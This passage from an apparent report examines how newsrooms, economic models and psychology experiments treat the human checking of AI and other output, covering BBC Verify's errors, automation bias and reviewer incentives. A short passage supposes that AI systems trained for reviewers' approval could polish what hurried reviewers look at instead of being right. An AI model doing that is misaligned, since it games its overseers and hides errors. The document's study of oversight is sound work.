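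The teams could also choose their subjects. Browne says some stories start with a news event like the school strike, and others with a pattern. In 2019 he saw a Red Crescent post reporting that air strikes in Syria had hit a hospital, medical facility or ambulance every 29 hours for five weeks, which led to a long investigation of whether the attacks were deliberate. He also takes up single cases that represent a wider abuse, such as the killings of Breonna Taylor and Ahmaud Arbery in 2020. The team picks a few items for their importance and spends as long on each as it needs. The next section calculates how much a small group can gain by choosing well.

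People can learn the skills, which makes the teams easier to staff. In autumn 2021 the University of California at Berkeley became the first college to offer a course on these techniques, and one of its graduates, Haley Willis, joined Browne's team. Alexa Koenig, who directs the university's Human Rights Center, told the Associated Press that news organisations regularly asked her for advice or students. Bellingcat publishes free material and runs online groups where beginners can practise. But a short course is not enough. Browne has seen people at major international newsrooms reach wrong conclusions because they did not fully understand the analysis, and he advises them to check their work with experienced colleagues.

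This kind of work is expensive. BBC Verify had 63 staff and an annual salary bill of £3.2 million, according to *Why does Verify need to employ over 60 members of staff?* (Rose, 2024), a critical investigation for the British website UnHerd. Rose examined just over 200 stories that Verify published in roughly its first 17 months. Salaries for that period come to about £22,000 per story, which overstates the cost because the same people also checked material for live pages, radio and television. Even a quarter of that sum would be several times the $1,250 price of the 25-hour magazine check described earlier. The comparison also favors the magazine, because the $1,250 excludes the writer's pay for reporting the story.

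### What the teams do not check

Open-source teams mostly examine pictures and claims from the outside world, and much less often their own colleagues' work. The BBC's coverage of the explosion at the Al Ahli hospital in Gaza in October 2023 is an example. A correspondent said on air that an Israeli air strike seemed the only likely cause. BBC Verify published three items on the explosion over the following days, and by the time of the last, the American government and many independent experts blamed a misfired rocket from inside Gaza. Verify's analysis could add to the record afterwards, but nobody had a chance to stop the remark before it aired, whereas a copy desk would have read a written version before publication.

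They also check only a tiny share of the material. Verify's 200 stories amount to about three a week, from an organisation that broadcasts around the clock. Ritchie and Cushion argue in *BBC Verify largely factchecks international stories* that it concentrates on events abroad and gives too little attention to British politics. This may be partly because a strike on a building produces video, and journalists can work out where it was filmed, whereas checking a claim about the cost of a tax policy involves disagreements between economists.

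Verify also made serious mistakes, the worst of which were errors of inference. In August 2024, during riots in Britain, it reported that white men in Hull had surrounded a car and attacked the "men of Asian heritage" inside. Its staff had compared images from the scene with social media profiles, used facial recognition software and named two of the alleged attackers. The police later told the BBC that the victims were Eastern European. The team had investigated the attackers carefully but had been too confident about the victims' ethnicity.

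In another article, Verify found that drivers in ethnically diverse areas paid more for car insurance and called the difference an "ethnicity penalty". The prices were real, but seven months later the BBC withdrew the article and admitted that it "had not established why premiums were higher".

A third case shows a risk of quoting witnesses when footage is inconclusive. In March 2024 six Verify journalists studied satellite photographs, videos and drone footage of an aid convoy in Gaza where 112 people had died the day before. They could not settle whether Israeli soldiers had shot most of the victims or whether a stampede had crushed them. They quoted a witness who described deliberate fire, and twelve days later added that he worked for Al Mayadeen, a Lebanese television station sympathetic to groups fighting Israel. Readers needed to know this, although, as the BBC pointed out, his job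 did not make his account false. A magazine checker who telephoned him would probably have asked who employed him.

Rose counted 12 stories that the BBC had corrected, clarified or withdrawn, about one in 20. Danny Cohen, a former director of BBC Television, called that "a very high number". The BBC rejected the calculation and said that many of these were updates that showed readers its working. The rate is a poor measure of accuracy because newspapers correct few of their errors, as Scott Maier's audit showed. The three stories above are better evidence of a problem.

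AI-generated video makes all of these checks harder. Many fakes used to be old clips with false captions, which journalists could expose in minutes by finding an earlier copy. Newly generated videos have no earlier copy, but neither do genuine videos of new events, so journalists have to go on to check the location, the shadows and independent footage. This makes genuine videos slower to verify as well as fakes. Hany Farid, a specialist in media manipulation, told Browne's team that detection tools are struggling to keep pace with the tools that make fakes.

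Browne expects audio to be even harder to verify, and one reason may be that a voice recording contains no rooflines or shadows. When the *Times* unit used intercepted radio messages between Russian soldiers in Ukraine, it checked them against video and witnesses from the town where the soldiers were operating. That took extra reporting and worked because the messages referred to events that other people had seen.

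Exposure to violent material, as well as working hours, limits how much a team can do. The staff look at killings and mutilated bodies day after day, and Browne says repeated exposure harms people even when they are far from the fighting. Managers at the *Times* track who sees what, spread the worst material among the staff and provide counselling. A freelance investigator has less protection and still has to earn a living. An employer that plans a reviewing job only by counting minutes per item will overestimate how much violent material a person can review.

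### The Washington Post and the BBC in 2026

On February 4, 2026, the *Post* laid off all its staff photographers and at least one reporter on its visual forensics team, Nilo Tabrizy. Al-Monitor's *Washington Post cuts 30% of staff, guts foreign desk, Mideast team* (2026) reports that she had just worked on a reconstruction of an attack in the Iranian city of Rasht, where security forces shot at protesters as they fled a burning bazaar. The Columbia Journalism Review had praised her coverage of Iran the week before. Two other visual forensics reporters on the Rasht story, Meg Kelly and Imogen Piper, had not said publicly whether they still had jobs.

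It is unclear from that week's accounts whether the forensics team survived, but it lost some of the colleagues it depended on. The paper dismissed its whole Middle East team, whose reporters knew the region and its people. It also gutted its design and data visualisation teams, according to Zedek in *Layoffs at The Washington Post gut an innovative newsroom*. A forensics reporter can still locate a video without these colleagues, but will find it harder to interview a witness in Rasht or turn the evidence into a map that readers can follow.

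Large audiences and prizes had not made the *Post* profitable. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the *Post* lost $100 million in 2024, and in early 2025 the *Post* had about 2.5 million digital subscribers, compared with 12.2 million for *The New York Times*. Millions of people may watch an investigation on YouTube without paying the newspaper that made it. Such investigations look safer at the *Times*, which is growing, although they still depend on what the executive editor chooses to fund.

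BBC Verify has fared better than that so far, but it has also become less ambitious. In June 2025 it started Verify Live, a blog that told readers in real time which claims the team was investigating and how. The blog also carried promotion, such as a June 2 post about a documentary on Britain's public finances by Ros Atkins, one of BBC Verify's best-known presenters. By May 2026 the blog had stopped. The Spectator's *BBC Verify's greatest hits* (2026), a hostile article, relays a report in *The Times* of London that Verify's executive editor had emailed staff to say the blog had been "on pause" and would not restart. The team continues within the BBC News website.

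It is also exposed to large cuts. The BBC wants to save £500 million over three years, about 10 percent of its annual costs, and to shed 1,800 to 2,000 jobs. BBC News must save £51 million of that. The June round covered about 200 news jobs and £25 million in savings, according to NewscastStudio's *BBC to cut 550 jobs in first round of cost cuts* (2026). In October the division announced that it would cut just over 100 more posts to save £5.5 million, Katz reports in *BBC News Proposes Cutting More Than 100 Jobs* (2026). It is unclear whether any of these jobs belong to Verify. BBC News still has to save £20.5 million, and its new director, Rachel Jupp, will present further plans early in 2027. If Verify's salary bill is still about £3.2 million, closing it would cover less than a sixth of the remaining savings.

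Verify may be more vulnerable politically than financially. Turness created it and has since left. While she ran BBC News, one insider complained to Rose that "it can only ever be declared a success". *The New Yorker*'s checkers relied on successive editors to back them, but Turness's successor may feel no obligation to a unit so closely tied to her.

Some colleagues object to having a separate unit. An opinion piece in UnHerd quotes a BBC employee who asked what Verify's staff thought everyone else was doing, "if not verifying the journalism we're publishing". The complaint is reasonable, since every reporter should check facts. But managers in the 1990s had a similar idea when they asked reporters to edit themselves, and some of those managers were soon rebuilding their copy desks. Reporters who are already short of time may skip checks that nobody else is assigned to do.

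### Fact-checkers and Meta's money

Fact-checking organisations such as PolitiFact had a different weakness, because many depended on one customer. Facebook, now Meta, began enlisting them at the end of 2016 to review posts on its platform, and its payments became a major source of income for many. The fact-checkers rated the posts, and the company decided how to act on the ratings, usually by labelling a post and showing it to fewer people.

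In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and rely instead on notes written by users. It kept the programme in other countries for the time being. American fact-checkers lost the income because Meta no longer wanted the service, although their work had not changed. A verification desk inside a newspaper can also lose its budget to a change of policy, but its managers suffer some of the embarrassment when errors get through, whereas Meta had less reason to worry about a false post that somebody else had written.

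The Reporters' Lab at Duke University counted about 440 active fact-checking projects in 2025, slightly fewer than the year before but roughly three times the 149 of February 2018. Like the newspaper census, this count has a limitation, because an organisation that lays off half its staff and publishes half as many checks still counts as one project.

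## Models of reviewing capacity: what happens when volume rises and reviewers do not

The newsroom record mixes the effects of rising output and staff cuts. Economists can separate them in a model by holding the number of reviewers constant and raising only their workload. Several 2026 papers do this for AI output. They are almost entirely theoretical, and their conclusions are only as good as their assumptions, but the basic arithmetic is hard to dispute.

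### The checked share

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, an economics paper on the difference between producing work and judging it, gives this formula:

checked share = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)}

G is the volume, the number of items an organisation produces in a given period. V is the reviewing capacity, such as the hours its reviewers have in that period. κ (kappa) is the human effort each item needs, so κG is the total human workload and V/(κG) is the share of it that reviewers can manage. The letter m is the share of checking that software can do at any volume, such as running tests or comparing a figure with a database. The "min" caps the result at 1, because reviewers cannot check more than the whole workload, even with time to spare.

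In Gan's example, software can do a fifth of the checking (m = 0.2) and the reviewers have time for half of the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. If volume doubles and the reviewers' hours stay the same, they have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.4. If software could do all the checking, the share would stay at 1 however much the organisation produced.

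The result of Gan's formula makes more sense as the fraction of the checking that gets done, though he calls it the fraction of items that can be checked. In his example, reviewers finish half the items and the other half get only the fifth of a check that software can do, which also adds up to 0.6. When volume doubles, the formula's result falls by a third, but the share of items that a person has properly reviewed falls by half, from 50 percent to 25.

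It also matters which checks the software takes over. If it handled only the clearly objective points in Susan Shapiro's study, such as names and dates, it would raise m to 0.16 but still miss more than nine tenths of the problems her checkers found. Researchers are also trying to automate harder checks. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a filter that screens out invalid mathematical work before experts read the rest.

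### An invented desk

Gan points out that his formula does not cover the error rate of unchecked work or how reviewers divide their attention. To illustrate both, suppose a desk can fully check 50 items a week, one item in ten has a flaw, and a full check catches 80 percent of flaws. When the organisation produces 50 items a week, 5 have flaws, the desk catches and corrects 4, and 1 is released uncorrected.

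Now suppose AI helps the organisation produce 200 items a week, and one in ten still has a flaw. The desk has several ways to deal with the 20 flawed items.

| What the desk does with 200 items | Flaws caught | Flaws released |
|---|---|---|
| Fully checks 50 items picked at random | 4 | 16 |
| Fully checks the 50 riskiest-looking items, which contain 60 percent of the flaws | about 10 | about 10 |
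| Gives every item a quarter of the usual time and catches 30 percent of flaws | 6 | 14 |
| Hires enough people to fully check all 200 | 16 | 4 |

With random checking, the desk removes 4 flaws a week however much the organisation produces, so extra items add as many published flaws as they would without a desk. Most of the decline in quality comes early. At 50 items a week, 2 percent of published items have a flaw. The figure rises to 6 percent at 100 items and 8 percent at 200, close to the 10 percent there would be with no checking.

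Checking every item briefly beats fully checking a random sample if a quarter of the time finds more than a quarter of the flaws that a full check would. The table assumes it does, because a reviewer probably notices the most obvious problems in the first few minutes. Some evidence suggests that shorter checks are worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents are less likely to be valid.

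Ranking is the best of the three options that need no new staff, but only if the desk can tell where the flaws are. If the riskiest-looking quarter contained just a quarter of the flaws, ranking would be no better than picking at random. Reviewers under pressure seem likely to rank anyway. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who glances at each AI draft and checks it only if it seems risky enough. As the queue grows, each minute spent on one draft delays more of the others, so the reviewer lets through drafts they would have checked when the queue was shorter.

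Reviewers could use an AI system's own confidence to decide which of its answers to check first. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy was to accept the AI's answer when it was confident and send the uncertain cases to people. Under that policy, nobody checks a confident mistake. Newsrooms had a similar problem with trusted authors. If *Der Spiegel* had ranked articles for checking by their authors' reputations, Claas Relotius's prize-winning articles would have come last.

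The organisation could also try to make fewer mistakes. To release only 1 flaw a week under random checking, it would have to cut its flaw rate by a factor of 16, to 1 item in 160. The 200 items would then contain 1.25 flaws on average, and the desk would catch about one every four weeks. Closing the desk would release only one more flaw a month, which makes the desk hard to defend. But the case for closing it depends on the output staying that clean, and the desk is the organisation's main way of finding out whether it does.

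### Hiring more reviewers

Gan keeps V fixed because he is describing the first effect of cheaper production, before anyone has time to hire. Naito asks how long hiring could keep up afterwards. He assumes that the workload grows by a constant percentage each year while the organisation adds the same number of reviewing hours each year, so the workload always exceeds reviewing capacity eventually. If the workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the staff offsets 2.6 years of growth, the time the workload takes to double. Even a permanent 95 percent cut in the workload would offset only 11.4 years of growth.

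Slower growth helps far more. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time before reviewers fall behind, so Naito recommends limiting how much work enters review. He is thinking of patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone can submit material and the institution cannot control how much arrives. The BBC had this problem with video from the public.

A company that uses AI to write its own reports decides how many to produce. Magazines had a rule that nothing went to print without a check, so they could print only as many pages as their staff could check. Many magazines did not apply the rule online, so it did not limit volume there.

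Naito's conclusion also depends heavily on his assumption about hiring. He also shows that reviewers would never fall behind if an organisation increased their number by the same percentage as its workload. A growing company might be able to afford that, but it may prefer to spend the money on people who produce the work, as *The New York Times* did in 2017.

### Why leaving work unchecked can pay

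*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers an explanation for choices like that. In its model, a firm gives a task to AI if that costs less than a human wage. It pays someone to verify the result only if verification costs less than the "verification budget", the most the firm will spend on safety for that task. When a task is cheap to automate but costs more to verify than the budget allows, the firm automates it and nobody checks the result.

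In one model, the cost of verification is the reviewer's wage times the delay before an error becomes visible, divided by the reviewer's experience. A programmer learns of some mistakes within milliseconds, when the code fails to compile, but an investor may not learn of a bad investment for years. An experienced reviewer can often judge the work without waiting. Experienced reviewers also charge more, and if their pay rises faster than their speed as they become scarce, verification gets more expensive.

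The size of the budget depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose the invented desk handles 200 items a week and a full check costs $100, or two hours at the usual starting rate for a freelance fact-checker. Each released flaw costs the firm $200 and costs customers or bystanders $1,500. If 10 percent of items are flawed and a check catches 80 percent of flaws, checking a random item prevents 0.08 flaws on average. That saves the firm $16 and everyone, including the firm, $136. The check is worth more than it costs, but the firm loses $84 by paying for it.

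If a court or regulator made the firm pay for the whole loss, the check would be worth $136 to the firm as well, and the firm would presumably pay for it. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour liability rules and insurance. But if flaws were half as common, the check would save only $68 in total, and skipping it would make sense for everyone.

The newsroom record fits this account quite well. Few people complained about the errors Scott Maier's audit found, so an ordinary mistake had almost no consequences for a newspaper. Several magazines, however, checked more carefully when they feared a lawsuit.

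Catalini and colleagues go much further. They expect AI's abilities to grow faster than people's capacity to verify, until the economy produces large amounts of output that looks useful but is not. They also warn against using AI to verify AI, because two similar systems would tend to make the same mistakes. This worry is reasonable, but they assume a large penalty for shared errors in their model and do not measure it. They also do not estimate how much unverified work firms already use. Their argument about the incentives of a single firm is much stronger than their forecast for the whole economy.

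### The cost of keeping reviewers alert

A firm that pays for reviewers may still not get careful review. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. They find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI makes fewer mistakes, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

Suppose the firm running the invented desk cannot see how carefully a reviewer reads, so it pays a bonus for every item that turns out to be correct. Reading an item carefully takes effort that the reviewer values at $2. When one item in ten has a flaw, careful reading raises the chance of a correct item by 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $25 to make the effort worthwhile. When one item in 160 has a flaw, careful reading raises the chance by only half a percentage point, so the bonus must be at least $400. A reviewer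 who approved everything unread would collect that bonus more than 99 percent of the time.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any scheme that pays only for correct results, the pay needed to motivate reviewers grows without limit as errors become rarer. Paying after random spot checks or when reviewers agree with each other does not help. With a simple bonus, the pay must rise at least in proportion to the rarity of errors, so if errors become sixteen times rarer, the pay must rise at least sixteenfold. More complicated bonuses might slow this growth, but they do not limit it.

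Their solution is for the firm to plant errors in a small, random share of the AI's outputs, record the right answers, and pay reviewers for each planted error they catch. If 5 percent of the desk's items contained a planted error and each catch paid $50, careful reading would earn the reviewer an extra $2 per item on average. This covers the reviewer's effort, and the cost to the firm stays the same however rarely the AI makes a mistake on its own.

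Planting errors to test reviewers works only if the reviewers cannot tell them from real ones. Someone has to invent convincing mistakes or save old ones, and reviewers spend part of their limited time on the planted items. But the firm would learn what share of errors its reviewers catch, which no newspaper in the earlier sections seems to have known about its copy desk.

Bastani and Cachon expect some firms to drop human review and accept the AI's occasional failures. Others may delay adopting better AI, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. They also suggest that an AI system with predictable weak spots is easier to supervise than one whose rare failures could happen anywhere, because reviewers can concentrate on those spots.

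Shapiro's fact-checkers found so many problems that they probably caught several an hour. The newsroom record is therefore little help in predicting how people behave when nearly everything they read is correct.

These models also treat reviewers as working only for money, but Veronica Cusack had no bonus to gain when she kept a misleading line about a charity number out of *Toronto Life*. Wharton argues that professional norms alone will not sustain reviewers' attention when AI rarely fails. That seems likely, but norms may still reduce the bonus needed to keep them attentive.

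### Fewer juniors now, fewer reviewers later

The models above treat the supply of able reviewers as given. Gan argues that people learn to judge work largely by producing it, making mistakes and finding out what a correct result requires. Junior employees do most of that producing. If AI does it instead and firms hire fewer juniors, the number of senior reviewers begins to fall only years later, when the missing juniors would have become senior.

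Suppose a profession has 100 senior reviewers. Each year 3.3 percent leave, and promoted juniors replace them. Juniors need ten years to qualify, and the number entering the profession suddenly halves. The number of seniors stays at 100 for ten years, then falls towards 50, taking about another 21 years to reach 75. A manager would see no shortage for the first decade, and fixing the shortage after that would take another decade of extra hiring.

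Gan considers delays of 6, 10 and 15 years, which would bring the full effect of any practice that juniors missed between 2022 and 2025 to the senior ranks in about 2031, 2035 or 2040. He calls this an untested hypothesis because his data end in 2025. The evidence on the earlier step, the loss of junior jobs, is mixed. He cites payroll research that found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. His own test, using a national survey, found no such effect on young workers, but the survey could not detect people who were never hired.

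He also distinguishes between having fewer seniors and having seniors who are worse at reviewing. Any cut in junior hiring will eventually reduce the number of seniors. Their average skill will fall only if people learn to judge work by producing it. Catalini and colleagues, who call the problem the "Missing Junior Loop", think simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience.

Experienced reviewers may lose skill too. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases people must work through themselves to stay competent, assuming they learn only from the AI's failures and forget when not practising. If they learn twenty times as fast as they forget (an invented ratio), they must work through a third of all cases when the AI fails one time in ten, and 89 percent when it fails one time in 160. People surely also learn something from checking correct answers,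 which would reduce the share. If they learned as much from correct answers as from failures, the share would no longer rise as the AI failed less often.

Magazines offer a partial comparison, since some used freelancers and briefly trained interns as checkers while their staff departments shrank. Skill per reviewer fell, as in Gan's hypothesis, but it fell at once because beginners replaced trained checkers. AI may instead remove the beginners, while experienced reviewers stay on and hide the loss of skill for years. The comparison rests on a few interviews, because there seems to be no count of how many trained checkers the interns and freelancers replaced.

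The delay may also explain why some newspapers could rebuild their copy desks so soon after abolishing them in the 1990s. They had moved their copy editors to other teams, so many people who knew the job probably still worked there. A newspaper that tried to rebuild its desk after fifteen years would have to train new copy editors first.

### Learning, reputation and authors who adapt

The desk in the example corrects the 4 flaws it finds each week, but the proportion of flaws it receives stays the same. A real desk could trace flaws to their source, as Isaac White did when he tracked repeat offenders at the New York *World*. If that halved the flaw rate, random checking would let through 8 flaws in 200 items instead of 16, fewer than the 10 that get through with ranking. Correcting an AI system could prevent the same mistake in every later item, at least until an update changes how the system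 behaves.

The firm in the example also suffers no damage to its reputation. A check that costs $100 and prevents 0.08 flaws pays for itself once each released flaw costs the firm $1,250. A scandal can cost far more, but most flaws never cause one, often because readers cannot recognise them. Concern for its reputation probably gives a firm good reason to check the few items that could badly embarrass it, but little reason to check the rest.

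The example also leaves out anyone trying to get flaws past the desk. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models this for academic papers. It uses almost the same capacity formula as Gan, without the mechanical share, to find how often reviewers can properly verify a paper. Otherwise, reviewers judge by signs that are easy to see, such as polish or a small gain on a standard test. An author divides effort between being right and looking good. As verification becomes rarer, looking good is rewarded more, and the author shifts effort towards it. If tools such as automated writing make appearances easy enough to produce, a selfish author does best by spending no effort on being right.

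In that case the flaw rate would rise as the checked share fell, and the desk would release more than 16 flaws. Catalini and colleagues expect something similar from AI agents, which pursue whatever their developers can measure, even when that differs from what people want. A system trained to win reviewers' approval might improve the features that hurried reviewers look at.

The shift would be hard to see from outside. You and colleagues calculate the correlation between a journal's scores and the true quality of its papers. If the misleading variation in appearances is as large as the real variation in quality, the correlation is 1 when reviewers verify every paper and still 0.8 when they verify only a quarter. The journal would therefore look respectable even though many of its authors had stopped trying to be right.

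## Experiments: people and machines as reviewers of AI output

Any model of reviewing capacity depends on an assumption about what share of errors a reviewer catches when properly checking an item. Psychologists have measured that share since the 1940s, first for people watching radar screens and later for airport screeners and radiologists. It depends on how long people have been working and how often there is anything to find.

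### Tired inspectors and rare faults

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could keep watch reliably. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. After the first half hour, they missed noticeably more jumps. Later researchers found the same decline in many other monotonous tasks.

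The jumps in Mackworth's test lasted only a moment, whereas an image in medical screening stays up until the reader moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. An AI-drafted letter also stays on the screen, so the decline in vigilance is probably a bigger problem for an operator who watches an agent's actions scroll past than for an employee who reads drafts.

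Rare faults are easier to miss in both jobs. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in simulated baggage scans. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Habit can be part of the cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that someone who has answered "nothing there" many times in a row gets quicker at it and may answer before looking properly.

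Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers.

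Adding more reviewers does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people labelled data for AI systems. In one set-up, 10 percent of items contained a target, and people missed more than half of the targets. Pooling several people's answers usually reduced errors, but it did not reduce misses in that set-up. A majority vote increases misses when each reviewer is more likely to miss a fault than catch it. For example, if three reviewers each independently miss 60 percent of faults, their majority vote misses about 65 percent.

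*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several remedies that Wolfe's group tried. Having two people search together did not help, and neither did forcing people to answer more slowly. Only bursts of common targets, with feedback on each answer, made people better at finding rare ones, but they also increased false alarms. This weakens the case for planting errors in AI output to keep reviewers alert. A firm that pays for each planted error caught gives its reviewers a reason to look, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that screening with planted cases did not find more cancers than having two people read each mammogram.

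When an AI system makes fewer mistakes, its reviewers therefore miss a larger share of those that remain. The table applies Wolfe's two miss rates to 1,000 AI drafts. This makes the generous assumption that people miss errors in drafts at the same rates as they miss targets in luggage.

| | Half the drafts flawed | One draft in 100 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts | 500 | 10 |
| Share the reviewers miss | 7% | 30% |
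| Flawed drafts caught | 465 | 7 |
| Flawed drafts released | 35 | 3 |
| Drafts read per flaw caught | about 2 | about 143 |

With the better system, customers still receive fewer flawed drafts, 3 instead of 35. Output would have to grow about twelvefold to cancel that gain, although Naito warns that failures increase whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls. But the reviewers now read 143 drafts for each flaw they stop, and a manager who sees that figure may well decide that they are not worth their salaries.

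### How many planted errors people catch

People who review AI output also see an answer before forming their own, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent.

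Doctors did no better with written drafts. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. On average they missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. Epocrates reports that between 35 and 45 percent of the flawed drafts went out unedited. Trust is a likelier explanation for this than the prevalence effect. Ninety percent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, and more than one draft in five had an error, which is too many for the prevalence effect to explain the misses.

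The simulation did not measure how a bad draft affects a doctor's own reasoning, but a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, came closer. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3 percent for the quality of their reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The trial compared good advice with partly bad advice,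 so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done without AI.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a much larger experiment, shows which errors reviewers miss. The researchers recruited 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same task.

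The workers caught 82 percent of the errors with wrong digits and about 77 percent of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught 31 percent of the errors that required applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Susan Shapiro's magazine checkers found that claims needing judgment were most often wrong, and reviewers in Beck and colleagues' experiment missed errors of that kind most often.

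### Time pressure, training and warnings

In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants under time pressure did not follow wrong AI suggestions more often, but their performance on those cases fell further than the time limit alone would explain. The experiment included few cases of automation bias, so it could have missed an effect of time pressure on how often this bias occurs. AI help improved performance overall.

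Users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described adjusting their checking to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. This resembles the way magazines triage checking by legal risk, except that each user sets the threshold alone. When short of time, users put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had done it. Some kept prompting and approving without thinking about the content, and checked only whether the final result worked. Some realised only later that they had stopped checking.

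Training did not solve the problem in the Pakistani trial. Every physician had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear whether the course reduced the damage.

Warnings did help in a follow-up trial. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how likely the recommendation was to be right, based on the average rating of three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher, though the margin of uncertainty is wide (1.4 to 13.9 points). Because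 they got both warnings together, it is unclear which one helped. A general accuracy figure is easy to display, while the light depends on other models being able to spot the error.

In the experiments behind *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people used an AI assistant to help judge whether sentences were factually correct. When the assistant showed its verdict, evidence and reasoning, people did worse on the sentences it had got wrong than they did with no help. They relied on it more sensibly when it showed only search results and evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong answers more.

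Employers could instead make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But the participants disliked the measures that worked best, and a company under time pressure would probably remove them.

Beck and colleagues made half of their workers type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was about the same as the other workers', at 68 percent compared with 66. An employer who cares mainly about missed errors should make errors easy to flag, and perhaps have someone else fix them.

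Paying for accuracy made no difference in the same experiment, but the bonus was small. The most accurate tenth of workers received an extra 75 pence, so the average worker could expect less than 8 pence on top of £1.95. The result is little evidence about the effect of the much larger bonuses in economists' models of vigilance.

Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Among those who had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall than enthusiasts. Workers who had not taken the survey performed about as well as the enthusiasts. A firm that appoints its keenest AI users as reviewers may therefore be choosing the people least suited to the job.

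Review has also worked well. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. Those errors were common, and many may have looked odd on the page. People and AI can also divide the work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the most accurate arrangement, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend, accepts the model's confident ratings and gives the remaining sentences to people. It was more accurate than either people or the model alone.

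### Routine, managers and consequences

Most of these reviewers spent about an hour checking invented material for strangers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, which leaves a gap between research and practice.

The artificial setting could exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the answers and an incentive to hurry. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. Biro's physicians, however, answered the kind of message that doctors answer every day and still missed two thirds of the flawed drafts.

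Doctors in a real clinic seemed more independent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a 2026 trial in which a chatbot assessed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not tell these specialists' notes from those of colleagues who had no chatbot, so the specialists were probably not copying the AI's assessments. But a doctor who copied a correct assessment would write much the same note as one who worked it out alone, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

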